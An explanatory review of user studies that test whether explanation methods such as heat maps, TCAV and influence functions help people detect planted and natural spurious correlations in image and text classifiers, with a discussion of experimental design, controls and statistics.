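# Do explanations help people find model bugs and spurious correlations? The evidence from user studies

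## What the studies test and the terms they use

An explanation of a machine-learning model is any output meant to show people why the model behaves as it does, such as a heat map laid over an image, a score for a concept like "stripes", or a list of training examples. Researchers often justify explanations as debugging tools, reasoning that people who can see what a model responds to can also see when it responds to the wrong thing. To test this claim, experimenters put a known fault into a model, show people the model with or without explanations, and count how many find the fault.

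Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe the situation that such experiments imitate. An engineer receives a trained model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays and that a hospital will soon use. Some of the X-rays have a hospital tag in the corner, and the model relies on that tag. The engineer does not know this, and nobody has suggested checking the tag. The question is whether an explanation could reveal the problem.

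### How a model comes to rely on a tag

The knee model is a classifier, which means it sorts inputs into classes, in this case grades of severity. It is trained on X-rays that specialists have already graded. The training procedure compares the classifier's outputs with those grades, computes the error as a single number (the loss), and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. Any feature that predicts the grades can help lower the loss, even if it has nothing to do with the knee. For example, if one hospital treats the worst cases and stamps its tag on every image, the tag will go with the grade "severe" throughout the training data, and responding to it will lower the loss. The tag is a spurious feature, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Much of the literature calls a rule built on such a feature a shortcut.

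Shortcuts tend to be simpler than the rule the designers intended, and researchers often cite this as the reason models learn them. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in regression models, relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data like the training data. More training on the same kind of data may not remove the reliance. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a component of an image model that concentrated on corner text in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. After they retrained the whole model, it still did so in 121 of the 123. They argue that training never penalises use of the text because it still predicts the label. They showed where the component attends, but not that the diagnoses depend on it. When they switched it off, predictions changed about as often on the unaffected images as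 on the affected ones.

The usual safeguard is a test set, data that developers hold back from training. It can reveal that a model has merely memorised its examples, but not that it relies on the tag if the tag also goes with severe arthritis in the test images. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned the positions. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels all pass the original test, so a score on that test cannot show which rule a network has learned.

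A study of real chest X-rays found a problem very similar to the one in the knee example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On new images pooled from the same two institutions, the model scored 0.931, while a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. When each hospital's patients were tested separately, so that knowing the hospital could not help, the model scored only 0.805 and 0.733. On images from an Indiana hospital network that had supplied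 no training data, it scored 0.815.

The group trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from those two institutions. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of the image could be used to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues then deliberately created the flaw by assembling sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varying only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because they rest on 39 cases of pneumonia, but it is clear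 enough that a stronger shortcut raised the score on the pooled test, which is the test developers normally run, and lowered it in Indiana.

An average score can also hide a flaw. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier model for collapsed lung that scored 0.940 on images with a chest drain and 0.770 on images without one. Chest drains treat collapsed lung, so the model did worse on patients who had not yet been diagnosed.

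To find these faults, researchers needed images from another hospital or a record of which patients had drains. The engineer with the knee model may have neither, which is a large part of why explanations are appealing. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies. Many said they could not validate a model on aggregate statistics alone and wanted to see how it reached its outputs. Many had tried popular explanation tools for this but were generally uneasy about them, mostly because the results were unstable and it was hard to see how the tools themselves worked.

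### What the person sees on screen

Most of the tools in these experiments produce post hoc explanations, which are computed for a trained model that wasn't designed to be readable. These explanations fall into three families. The alternative is an additive model, which a person can read directly.

**Feature attribution** gives each part of an input a score for how much it mattered to the output. For an image the scores appear as a heat map (also called a saliency map), so the engineer would see a knee X-ray with some areas lit up, and would hope to find the light on the joint. For a table of data the scores usually appear as bars, one for each column. The methods differ in how they arrive at the scores:

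- *Gradient* asks how much the score for a class, say "severe", would change if one pixel changed very slightly. Calculus gives the answer for all pixels at once, but the maps tend to be speckled.
- *SmoothGrad* adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, repeats this many times (50 in the 2022 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues) and averages the maps.
- *Integrated Gradients* starts from a baseline image, often an all-black one, and moves in small steps to the real image. A pixel's score is its average gradient along the way, multiplied by the difference between its real value and its baseline value. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the X-ray therefore scores zero whatever the model does with it.
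- *LIME*, whose inventors demonstrated it on a classifier that took snow as the mark of a wolf, needs no access to the model's interior. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance with patches of the image hidden, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model that matches them in the neighbourhood of that one input. The simple model's weights are the scores.
- *SHAP* borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A feature's score is what it adds to the prediction, averaged over combinations of the other features. The exact sum is usually too long to compute, so SHAP approximates it.

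**Concept-based explanation** describes a model's behavior using ideas a person can name. The usual method is TCAV, from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It produces a bar chart with one bar per concept. To test the hospital tag, the engineer would collect images with tags and random images without them, run both sets through the model, and record the activity in one of its inner layers. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of recordings, and the direction at right angles to its dividing line stands for "more tag". For every X-ray in the class "severe", TCAV then checks whether a small push in that direction would raise the model's score for "severe". The TCAV score is the share of X-rays for which it would, so 0.9 means nine in ten. The score does not measure the size of the effect.

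Any set of images yields a direction, but the direction may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and discard any concept whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. The engineer still has to think of the tag before TCAV can test it.

**Training-point ranking** shows the engineer a row of training examples beside the X-ray being examined, with the most influential first. If the X-ray and all the top examples have a tag, the model may be relying on the tag. An example's influence is how much the model's error on the X-ray would change if the model were retrained without that example. Influence functions estimate this change without retraining. The formula is −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train), where the two ∇L terms describe how the errors on the test image and the training image respond to small changes in the model's parameters,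 and H describes how the total training loss curves around the current parameters. For a large network, H is too large to work with directly, and the estimates can be inaccurate. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) instead computed influence on a simpler linear model trained to mimic the network.

**Additive models** need no separate explanation because their prediction is a sum of terms, one per feature, such as f₁(age) + f₂(weight) + f₃(blood pressure). Each term is a curve, so a person can look at the age curve and see a strange spike. The experiments use these generalised additive models (GAMs) mainly for tables. They do not suit raw images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. Hong and colleagues point out that even a transparent model becomes hard to follow once it has enough variables.

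### Three places a bug can come from

The hospital tag is only one kind of bug. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) classifies bugs by where they arise.

Some bugs come from the training data. These include the tag and wrong labels, such as a healthy knee labelled "severe". Others are in the model's parameters. For example, a coding error might reset part of a trained network to random values just before use. The rest come from test inputs that are unlike the images the model was trained on. Zech and colleagues found a natural example at Mount Sinai, where the emergency department's scanners stored images in inverted colours, with air showing white. A model trained only on ordinary X-rays could easily make mistakes on those images.

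The scheme covers ordinary supervised learning, and a real failure may combine several causes. It is useful because different bugs have different symptoms. A network with scrambled parameters tends to give visibly wrong answers, so a person may catch the bug without any explanation. The knee model gives mostly right answers as long as the tags keep predicting the label. Its bug is therefore harder for a person to catch, which makes it a better test of whether explanations help.

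### Contained, noticed, acted on

The question of whether an explanation helped the engineer has three parts: whether the explanation contains the sign of the defect, whether the engineer notices it, and whether the engineer acts on it by refusing to approve the model. A heat map contains the sign if the tag is highlighted, and more strongly than it would be for a sound model, meaning one without the defect.

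Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) separate the first two in an experiment in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They took census-style data and, in some versions, replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average age, 38. People had to say whether a given model had trained on a corrupted version. The researchers also trained a program to do the task from the same information, to gauge how much that information revealed about the answer.

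| Information supplied | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 100% | 67% |
| Additive model (GAM) | 100% | 64% |
| LIME scores | 76% | 48% |
| Predictions only | 67% | 41% |

The explanations from SHAP and the additive model fully showed the evidence of the bug, but people picked up only part of it. LIME's explanations showed only weak evidence, and people who used them did no better than chance. Each group practised on 15 cases first. The human figures are approximate because each group had only 20 online workers.

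Noticing a fault does not guarantee that people will act on it either. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier on birds against sky and dogs against bamboo forest, and confirmed that the heat maps highlighted the backgrounds. They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a dog-breed classifier with the same kind of background fault. For every type of heat map, most participants reported that it did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Yet some participants still recommended the model for sale, and the median answers were 2, 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 (definitely do not recommend) to 5.

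The user studies test whether people notice a sign of a problem in an explanation and act on it, which is possible only if the explanation shows the sign. When Adebayo and colleagues (2022) used a blurred background instead of a tag as the spurious feature, none of the four attribution methods they tried reliably showed that the model relied on it. They confirmed the reliance by measuring how often adding the blur changed the model's answer, which they call the spurious score. A study that counts only right and wrong verdicts would record the same failure for a person who approved the model because the heat map didn't show this reliance as for one who overlooked a highlighted tag.

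## Planting a defect and checking that the model has it

To measure whether people can find a fault, experimenters need a model that they know has one. They usually create it by data contamination, which means altering the training data and then training the model normally. The method is most fully developed for image classifiers, but researchers have also overwritten values in a table's columns and trained hidden behaviours into language models.

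### Adding a signal to the training images

For their 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues used three kinds of images: hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a signal and the class it will stand for, known as the aligned class. On the hand X-rays this was "pre-puberty".
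2. Add the signal to the training images of that class and leave the other classes alone.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered images.
4. Test whether the classifier does in fact rely on the signal.

They trained five models for each condition, each from a different random start, so that no result hung on a single training run.

Two of their signals, a hospital tag reading "MGH" and a pair of vertical stripes, were easy to see. They class the third, a blur applied to the background, as non-visible. A reviewer may see that the background is slightly soft without recognizing the blur as a signal. Each signal was in a known part of the image, so the experimenters could tell which area an ideal heat map should highlight.

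Swapped backgrounds are another visible signal. In their 2020 user study, Adebayo and colleagues planted a signal in every class, rather than just one, by giving each of ten dog breeds its own background in the training images: Chihuahuas stood against blue sky, Newfoundlands on sand dunes and Great Pyrenees in snow.

The fourth step is necessary because a model may not learn a signal that the experimenters plant. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and planted one of three signals: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The signal matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the images. They then tested the trained network on the clothing alone and on the signal alone. With the coloured square, the network did better on the signal than on the clothing at all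 three percentages. With backgrounds and colour casts, it relied mostly on the clothing at 50%, and relied mostly on the signal only as the percentage rose.

### The spurious score

To compute the spurious score, Adebayo and colleagues start from images that do not contain the signal and set aside any that the model already puts in the aligned class. They add the signal to the rest and count how many switch to the aligned class:

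spurious score = images that switch to the aligned class ÷ images that could have switched

In an invented example, a knee model is trained with a tag on every "severe" X-ray and then grades 500 new X-rays without tags. It grades 100 of them as severe. The experimenters paste the tag onto the other 400, and 352 change to "severe", so the model's score is 352/400 = 0.88. A second model, trained on unaltered images, also grades 100 as severe, but only 24 of the other 400 change when the tag is added, so its score is 24/400 = 0.06.

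If the experimenters counted the first 100 as hits instead of setting them aside, the second model would score 124/500, or about 0.25, and would seem to depend moderately on a tag that barely affects its predictions.

The study treats a model as spurious if it scores above 0.85 for one of the signals. It treats a model as normal only if it scores below 0.1 for all three signals in each of the five classes, which makes fifteen scores. This strictness is useful because a "normal" model that depended on the tag in some other way would make a poor comparison. Models with intermediate scores, such as 0.4, belong to neither group, so the experiments do not show how people would judge a model that relies on the tag some of the time.

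The score is good evidence of reliance because the experimenters change only one thing about each image. But it shows only whether the signal is enough to produce the answer. A model could score 0.88 and still recognise a severe knee that has no tag. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a check in both directions. The experimenters put a coloured patch on a varying share of the dog pictures in a training set. As that share rose, the network got worse at recognising ships with the patch and dogs without it. The result for dogs shows that the network had come to depend on the patch to recognise them.

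### Making the signal necessary

In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues instead tested their bird-and-dog network on the sky and bamboo backgrounds without any animals, and it was right 97% of the time. They took this as proof that the network had learned the backgrounds, and concluded that a correct heat map should highlight only the background.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) argue in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that the second step doesn't follow. They trained a model on the same dataset and found that it was highly accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone, and on the two together, so it had learned to use either one. A heat map that highlights the dog might then be accurate, and an experimenter who marked it wrong would be blaming the explanation for what the model had learned.

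Their remedy is a semi-natural dataset of real images, altered so that a model has to use the alteration to be accurate. They took photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the bird predicts its label. Then they altered every photograph with one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark, and left the rest unchanged. A network that ignores the watermark should be right about half the time, so one that is nearly always right must be using it. With 200 test images, the chance of guessing at least 95% correctly is below 10⁻⁴⁰.

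They trained 100 networks this way, using watermarks, blurring, noise and changes in brightness or hue. Of these, 70% passed 95% accuracy. None of the five heat-map methods consistently put all its weight on the altered region. SHAP did best, with 69% of its weight there on average, but the region covered 40% of the image.

The method also works for text. Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A network learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of its total attention weight, which some researchers treat as a measure of each word's importance. That was only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

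These experiments also showed that a network can recognise the unmarked class by the *absence* of a watermark. The correct heat map for an unmarked photograph then highlights an empty patch, but the heat maps often captured a watermark's presence better than its absence. An engineer would face the same difficulty with an untagged knee that the model calls "mild", since the missing tag may be the reason for the grade.

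With fully random labels, the network learns nothing about birds, and no company would consider deploying it. Zhou and colleagues can make the network more realistic by keeping each original label with probability *r* and flipping it otherwise, where *r* = 0.5 is the fully random case. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the network is nearly perfect. Without the watermark it could reach at most 80% accuracy, so it must be using the watermark to some extent, and Shapley values give a lower bound on how much. The watermark alone adds 50 points to the 50% accuracy of guessing. Added after the bird's real features, it still contributes at least 20. The average is 35 of the 50 points that the network gains over guessing, so at least 70% of the credit belongs to the watermark. In general the minimum share is 1.5 − *r*. As *r* rises above 0.5, the bird can matter more, and the experimenters know less exactly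 what a correct explanation would look like.

Random labels are also better for testing explanation methods than for testing people. Anyone who could tell the two terns apart would see that half the network's answers were wrong, and could reject the network without an explanation.

### Whether the test images carry the signal

In a study with human reviewers, the choice of test images largely determines how hard the task is. If the spurious signal appears in the test images the same way it did in the training images, the model's answers look right, and only the explanation can reveal the fault. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2020 when they tested the spurious dog model on dogs in front of their usual scenes. If they had put the Chihuahuas against snow instead of sky, the model might have started calling them Great Pyrenees, and a participant who knew dogs could have rejected the model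 without looking at the heat map.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) give an idea of how large the difference is. For each two-class task, they picked 1,000 images so that a signal matched the class in 98% of them. They then measured accuracy on held-out images with the same correlation, and on new images with all four combinations of class and signal weighted equally.

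| Task | Planted signal | Correlation kept | All combinations weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of background | 97.5% | 51.1% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% |
| Cancer in tissue images | Colour tint from the hospital | 99.0% | 55.3% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% |

A reviewer would see the cancer model make almost no mistakes on the first kind of image, but do little better than chance on the second. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, uses an even harsher test set, in which every example contains a signal that points to the wrong label. This is a good way to expose a model's weakness, but it would be a poor test of whether explanations help, because people could see the fault from the outputs alone.

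The harder arrangement is also closer to the position of the engineer with the knee model, whose test X-rays probably have the same tags.

### How planted defects differ from natural ones

One objection to planting defects is that real faults are messier. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a shortcut "perfect" if it appears in every example of one class and in no other class, and "soft" if it is just more common in some classes than in others. A tag on every pre-puberty X-ray and no others is a perfect shortcut. Natural shortcuts are often soft, and a model can use a soft shortcut alongside relevant features.

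One of the datasets that Delzer and Bender used contains a signal that nobody planted. The model must sort 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles into "primordial" and "growing". The correct criterion is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. A rule based only on size would get about 82% of the images right, compared with 98% for the planted signals. The trained model scored 84.5% on ordinary test images and 72.5% with the four combinations of class and size weighted equally, a much smaller drop than for most of the planted signals. It is also less clear how a reviewer should judge this signal. Size is the wrong criterion, but it does carry information about maturity, whereas a pasted tag carries none about the bones. Adebayo and colleagues accept that deciding whether a signal is spurious takes domain expertise. Their participants did not have to make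 that decision, because planting a tag settled it in advance.

Planted defects also tend to come one at a time and stay in one place. By contrast, Zech and colleagues' chest X-ray model could have identified the hospital from most regions of the image, so a heat map had no single patch to pick out. The survey notes a trade-off, since datasets with shortcuts that people can easily see usually have simpler ones.

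Participants who had no hint about the planted signal did not reliably reject models that depended on it very heavily, which is some evidence that people would miss natural defects too. But natural defects can be easier to recognize because they mean something to an expert. A radiologist knows what a chest drain is and why a model shouldn't need one to diagnose a collapsed lung, while a pair of stripes on an X-ray has no medical meaning. Success with a planted tag is even weaker evidence about natural defects, because it may depend on the tag being conspicuous.

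Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to plant more realistic features. Experimenters can also study shortcuts that are already in the data, but then they need a different way to confirm that the model relies on them. *UNMASK* (2026) offers one for text classifiers. It takes real examples that contain a cue but whose correct label is not the one that usually goes with it, and checks whether the model predicts the usual label more often on these than on examples without the cue. If a word is common in positive reviews, for instance, the test looks at negative reviews that contain it. This is close to the spurious score, except that nobody has added the word. Reviews that contain the word may also differ in other ways, so the method uses this test only as a screen before generating altered versions of the text to test the cue directly.

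## Choosing the comparison group, the participants and the measure of success

Once experimenters have a model with a confirmed defect, they must decide who will examine it, what those people will see, and what will count as finding the defect. The same tool can seem useful or useless depending on these choices, so readers of a study should check them before looking at the result.

### What to compare the explanation with

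The basic control is a group that sees the inputs and the model's predictions but no explanation, because people can learn a lot from predictions alone. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used pictures of two invented animals made of blocks, whose legs were positioned differently. The model also relied on the animals' colour and, to a lesser extent, on the shape of the blocks. Participants had to say whether each of five attributes mattered to the model.

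In the study by Sixt and colleagues, the control group saw a grid of 50 images, sorted by how strongly the model's output favoured one animal over the other, and got 80.8% of the answers right. A second group saw counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered step by step to shift the model's answer, and got 84.5%, too small a difference to rule out chance. A third group saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the model, and got only 32%. Every group saw the same number of images, so that none had an advantage from seeing more. Without the control group, 84.5% would have looked like strong evidence for counterfactuals. Everyone in the 54-person study by Adebayo and colleagues saw heat maps, so its results cannot show whether heat maps helped.

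A tougher comparison is with a simpler aid, such as similar training examples. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether an image classifier's labels were correct. On a broad collection of images, people who saw only the label and the classifier's confidence score were right 72.4% of the time. Heat maps from a popular method, Grad-CAM, brought this to 72.6%, and the three most similar training images brought it to 76.1%. On dog breeds, the similar images lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%. The researchers also tested an automatic rule that accepted any label above a set confidence. On ordinary dog photographs, the rule was right 81% of the time, more often than people with or without heat maps.

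An explanation may also help just by making people look harder, whatever it contains. Experimenters can check this by giving some people a fake explanation. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) did this with a biased classifier of huskies and wolves. Its fake was a heat map of the visually striking parts of each picture, computed without the classifier. After three rounds of practice, people predicted the classifier's answers correctly 62.9% of the time with no explanation, 61.4% after practising with the fake maps and 84.1% after practising with real maps from Grad-CAM. This is good evidence that the content of the real maps mattered. The paper also concludes that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for that is weaker, because in a second task, on leaves, people did slightly better with the fake maps than with no explanation. For tables of data, experimenters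 can make a similar fake by rearranging the feature names.

Studies can also vary how wrong the explanations are. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four groups highlights that overlapped the relevant region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted a simulated AI's decisions less well at 70% than at 100%, but a further drop to 55% made no difference.

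### Who takes part and what they know

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues randomly divided 200 people into two groups and told only one group about the possible spurious signals. The informed group's task was like confirming a suspicion, while the other group was in a position like that of the engineer with the knee model. People's success at the first task isn't evidence that they would succeed at the second.

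Experimenters can also give hints without meaning to. Asking "How relevant is colour?" gives participants a reason to suspect colour. In the census experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants got feedback on practice cases with the same bug, so they were learning to recognise that bug, which is much easier than discovering a new one. Definitions can also be hints. In a pilot for a task about furniture prices, the same researchers explained that a positive importance score meant that a measurement contributed to a high price. Several participants used this as a strategy for answering, although a positive score for length does not mean that a longer item would cost more, so the researchers shortened the definition.

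Each person can try every condition (a within-subjects design) or only one (between-subjects). Within-subjects designs usually need fewer people, because each person's skill is the same in every condition. But someone who has noticed a highlighted tag will keep looking for tags after the heat map is gone. *CoAX* (2026), an experiment on how people reason from explanations, therefore gave each participant only one type. A mixed design is often the best compromise. The type of explanation and the briefing can vary between people, while each person judges both sound and defective models in random order.

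Lay people are cheap to recruit online and suit tasks that need no expertise. Sixt and colleagues invented the animals in their study so that anyone could become an expert within minutes. But lay people may not behave like engineers. A reviewer of the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues noted that someone who knows machine learning would already be wary of spurious correlations. Students may have some of that knowledge, but they are poor substitutes for doctors or pilots when the tool is meant for those professions.

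Practitioners are the best participants for most purposes, but they are hard to recruit. Nguyen and colleagues had 11 experts and 320 lay people. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study with professional fraud analysts, who had to take time away from their regular work. None of the three explanation methods improved the analysts' decisions compared with the model's score alone. A paper's "practitioners" may also include people with little knowledge of machine learning. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) use the word for their participants, but only 51 of the 200 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had limited or no familiarity with the field.

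Exclusions can also distort a comparison. Sixt and colleagues began their main analysis with 80 people per group, then removed those whose written answers suggested carelessness or a serious misunderstanding. They removed 9 people from the control group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. If people are excluded because the explanations confused them, the results for those who remain will make the explanations look better than they are.

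### What counts as finding the defect

The 1-to-5 recommendation scale that Adebayo and colleagues used resembles a real reviewer's decision, but the rating depends on both what people noticed and how much it bothered them. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Other participants may give a low rating because the heat map looks odd.

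A median rating of 3 is especially hard to interpret. Everyone may have been unsure, or nearly half the group may have found the fault while the rest approved the model. A cautious median rating therefore doesn't show that participants detected the fault. Asking for their reasons helps, but another reviewer of the 2020 study noted that participants could apparently select only one, so anyone who had used both the predictions and the heat map had to choose between them.

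Asking people to name the defect is more direct, but a list of options makes guessing easier. Three of the five attributes in the study by Sixt and colleagues mattered to the model, so a participant who called every attribute relevant would score 60% and would never miss the colour bias. The counterfactual group identified colour more often than the control group (82% against 59%) in an unplanned analysis. It also wrongly called the background relevant more often (21% against 4%), partly because the altered images changed the background colour slightly. An open question prevents this kind of guessing, but somebody has to grade the answers, and people can't always put into words what they have learned. Some participants in the study by Baer and colleagues predicted the AI's decisions well but described the wrong pattern.

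Participants can be scored on whether they correctly accept or reject each prediction, or the whole model. A reviewer who accepted every grade from the knee model would nearly always be right but would never discover the defect. A study of model bugs should therefore have participants judge the whole model.

Other studies ask people to predict the model's output, which can be too coarse a measure. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) trained a simple model to spot fake hotel reviews and showed some participants how much weight it gave to each word. Later, without seeing the weights, these participants predicted the model's output no better than the control group (54.5% against 53.1%). But when they edited reviews to lower the model's confidence, they lowered it by 8.9 points on average, against 5.9 for the control group. They had learned something about individual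 words but could not use it to predict the model's output.

Participants' stated confidence is easy to collect, but it is the least informative measure of whether they can detect bugs. Chen and Talwalkar describe another study, on matching papers with reviewers, in which people given explanations were more confident but made worse decisions. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, which users of a real tool cannot know. More trust is a bad outcome if the model is defective, yet the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) notes that researchers who aim to raise trust tend to neglect whether explanations help people spot wrong predictions.

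### Why the study needs a sound model

Experimenters need to know how often reviewers reject sound models as well as defective ones. Suppose a study includes only defective models, and reviewers reject 50% of them without a tool and 70% with it. The tool may have helped reviewers recognize defects, but the same result would appear if it had only made them more suspicious of every model.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates suspicion from discrimination. Its measure of sensitivity is

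d′ = z(share of defective models rejected) − z(share of sound models rejected)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Thus z(50%) is 0, z(20%) is −0.84, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(40%) is −0.25. A d′ of 0 means that reviewers cannot tell the models apart. In this invented example, they also reject more sound models when they have the tool:

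| | Defective models rejected | Sound models rejected | Correct verdicts, with equal numbers of each | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 50% | 20% | 65% | 0.84 |
| With the tool | 70% | 40% | 65% | 0.78 |

The tool made people more suspicious of the models but no better at telling good ones from bad ones. That might still be useful in a hospital, where approving a bad model could do more harm than rejecting a good one. However, a hospital could get the same effect without the tool by telling its reviewers to be stricter.

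The 2022 study had a similar result. Among blinded participants, the median recommendation for both the sound and the defective model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with training-point ranking. If Adebayo and colleagues had tested only the defective model, the lower rating would have looked like partial success.

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes another set-up, in which experimenters show people a sound and a defective model side by side and ask which they prefer. Being suspicious of models in general doesn't help participants here, because they have to pick one. Under the standard assumptions of the theory, the reviewers in the example would choose correctly about 72% of the time without the tool and 71% with it. However, this set-up doesn't match the situation of the engineer with the knee model, who has only one model to look at.

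### How many people to recruit

For a single yes-or-no verdict per person, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the tool. The 7.85 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 50% to 70%, n is 7.85 × 0.46 ÷ 0.04, or about 90 people per group. A rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385. With only 20 per group, a study would miss the larger rise about three times in four, so a null result from it would mean very little.

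A study needs even more participants to show that the tool helps people tell defective models from sound ones. Suppose the tool raises the rejection rate for defective models from 50% to 70% and leaves the rate for sound models at 20%. If each person judges one model, with or without the tool, the study needs about 150 people in each of the four groups to show that the tool affects the two rates differently.

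Studies often manage with fewer participants because each person answers many questions. In the census experiment, groups of 20 people with 15 test cases each were enough to detect a difference between SHAP and predictions alone. But answers from the same person tend to be similar, so 20 people giving 15 answers each provide less information than 300 people giving one answer each. Repeated questions also help little in studies of unknown defects, because a person can discover the hospital tag only once. The number of participants needed also depends on the outcome and the analysis. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which studied a chat tool that corrects misreadings of explanations, calculated that detecting a medium-sized effect would require 53 people in each of six conditions, 318 in all.

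Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000 on their study, including pilots and software, and estimated that comparing one explanation method with their control would cost £1,400. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 128 (0.7%) had tested a method with people.

That figure is probably too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user test" but not for "user study". An earlier survey that they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that one in five included tests with users. The quality of the studies is also a problem, because 13 of the 128 papers did not report the number of participants and many measured little more than whether people found the method explainable.

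### Simulated users as a first test

Before paying participants, researchers can test an explanation with SimEvals, the method Chen and colleagues used for the census task. The researchers train a program on examples of exactly what a participant would see, each labeled with the right answer, and then test it on examples they held back. If the program does no better with the explanation than without it, the explanation is a poor candidate for a human study.

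In the furniture task, the question was whether an item's price would rise if its length increased. The program reached 99.7% accuracy with LIME, 64.9% with SHAP and 60.3% with no explanation. People then scored 69% with LIME, 41% with SHAP and 49% with no explanation, so the program had picked the right method to test. The program also helped the researchers design the census study. It detected the bug 63% of the time when given SHAP scores for one person in the data, 84% for ten people and almost 100% for a hundred, so the researchers showed participants plots that covered 1,000 people at once.

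A high score from the program only shows that an explanation is worth testing on people, who may get tired, misread a chart or trust a picture because it looks scientific. The program has also trained on labelled examples of the bug, so it simulates someone who knows what to look for rather than a blinded reviewer. A low score is more informative, but it isn't conclusive because people may have knowledge that the program lacks.

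Language models can also stand in for users, and they need no training on the task. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), two models made 2,730 judgements about forecasts of a household's electricity use. Written explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. The same two models had written the explanations, and no people took part, so the result still needs to be tested in a human study.

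## Confirming a spurious feature that is already suspected

Explanations have worked best when people already suspected a feature or could see it on the screen. As evidence, researchers usually cite an experiment with 27 students and a classifier of wolves and huskies.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

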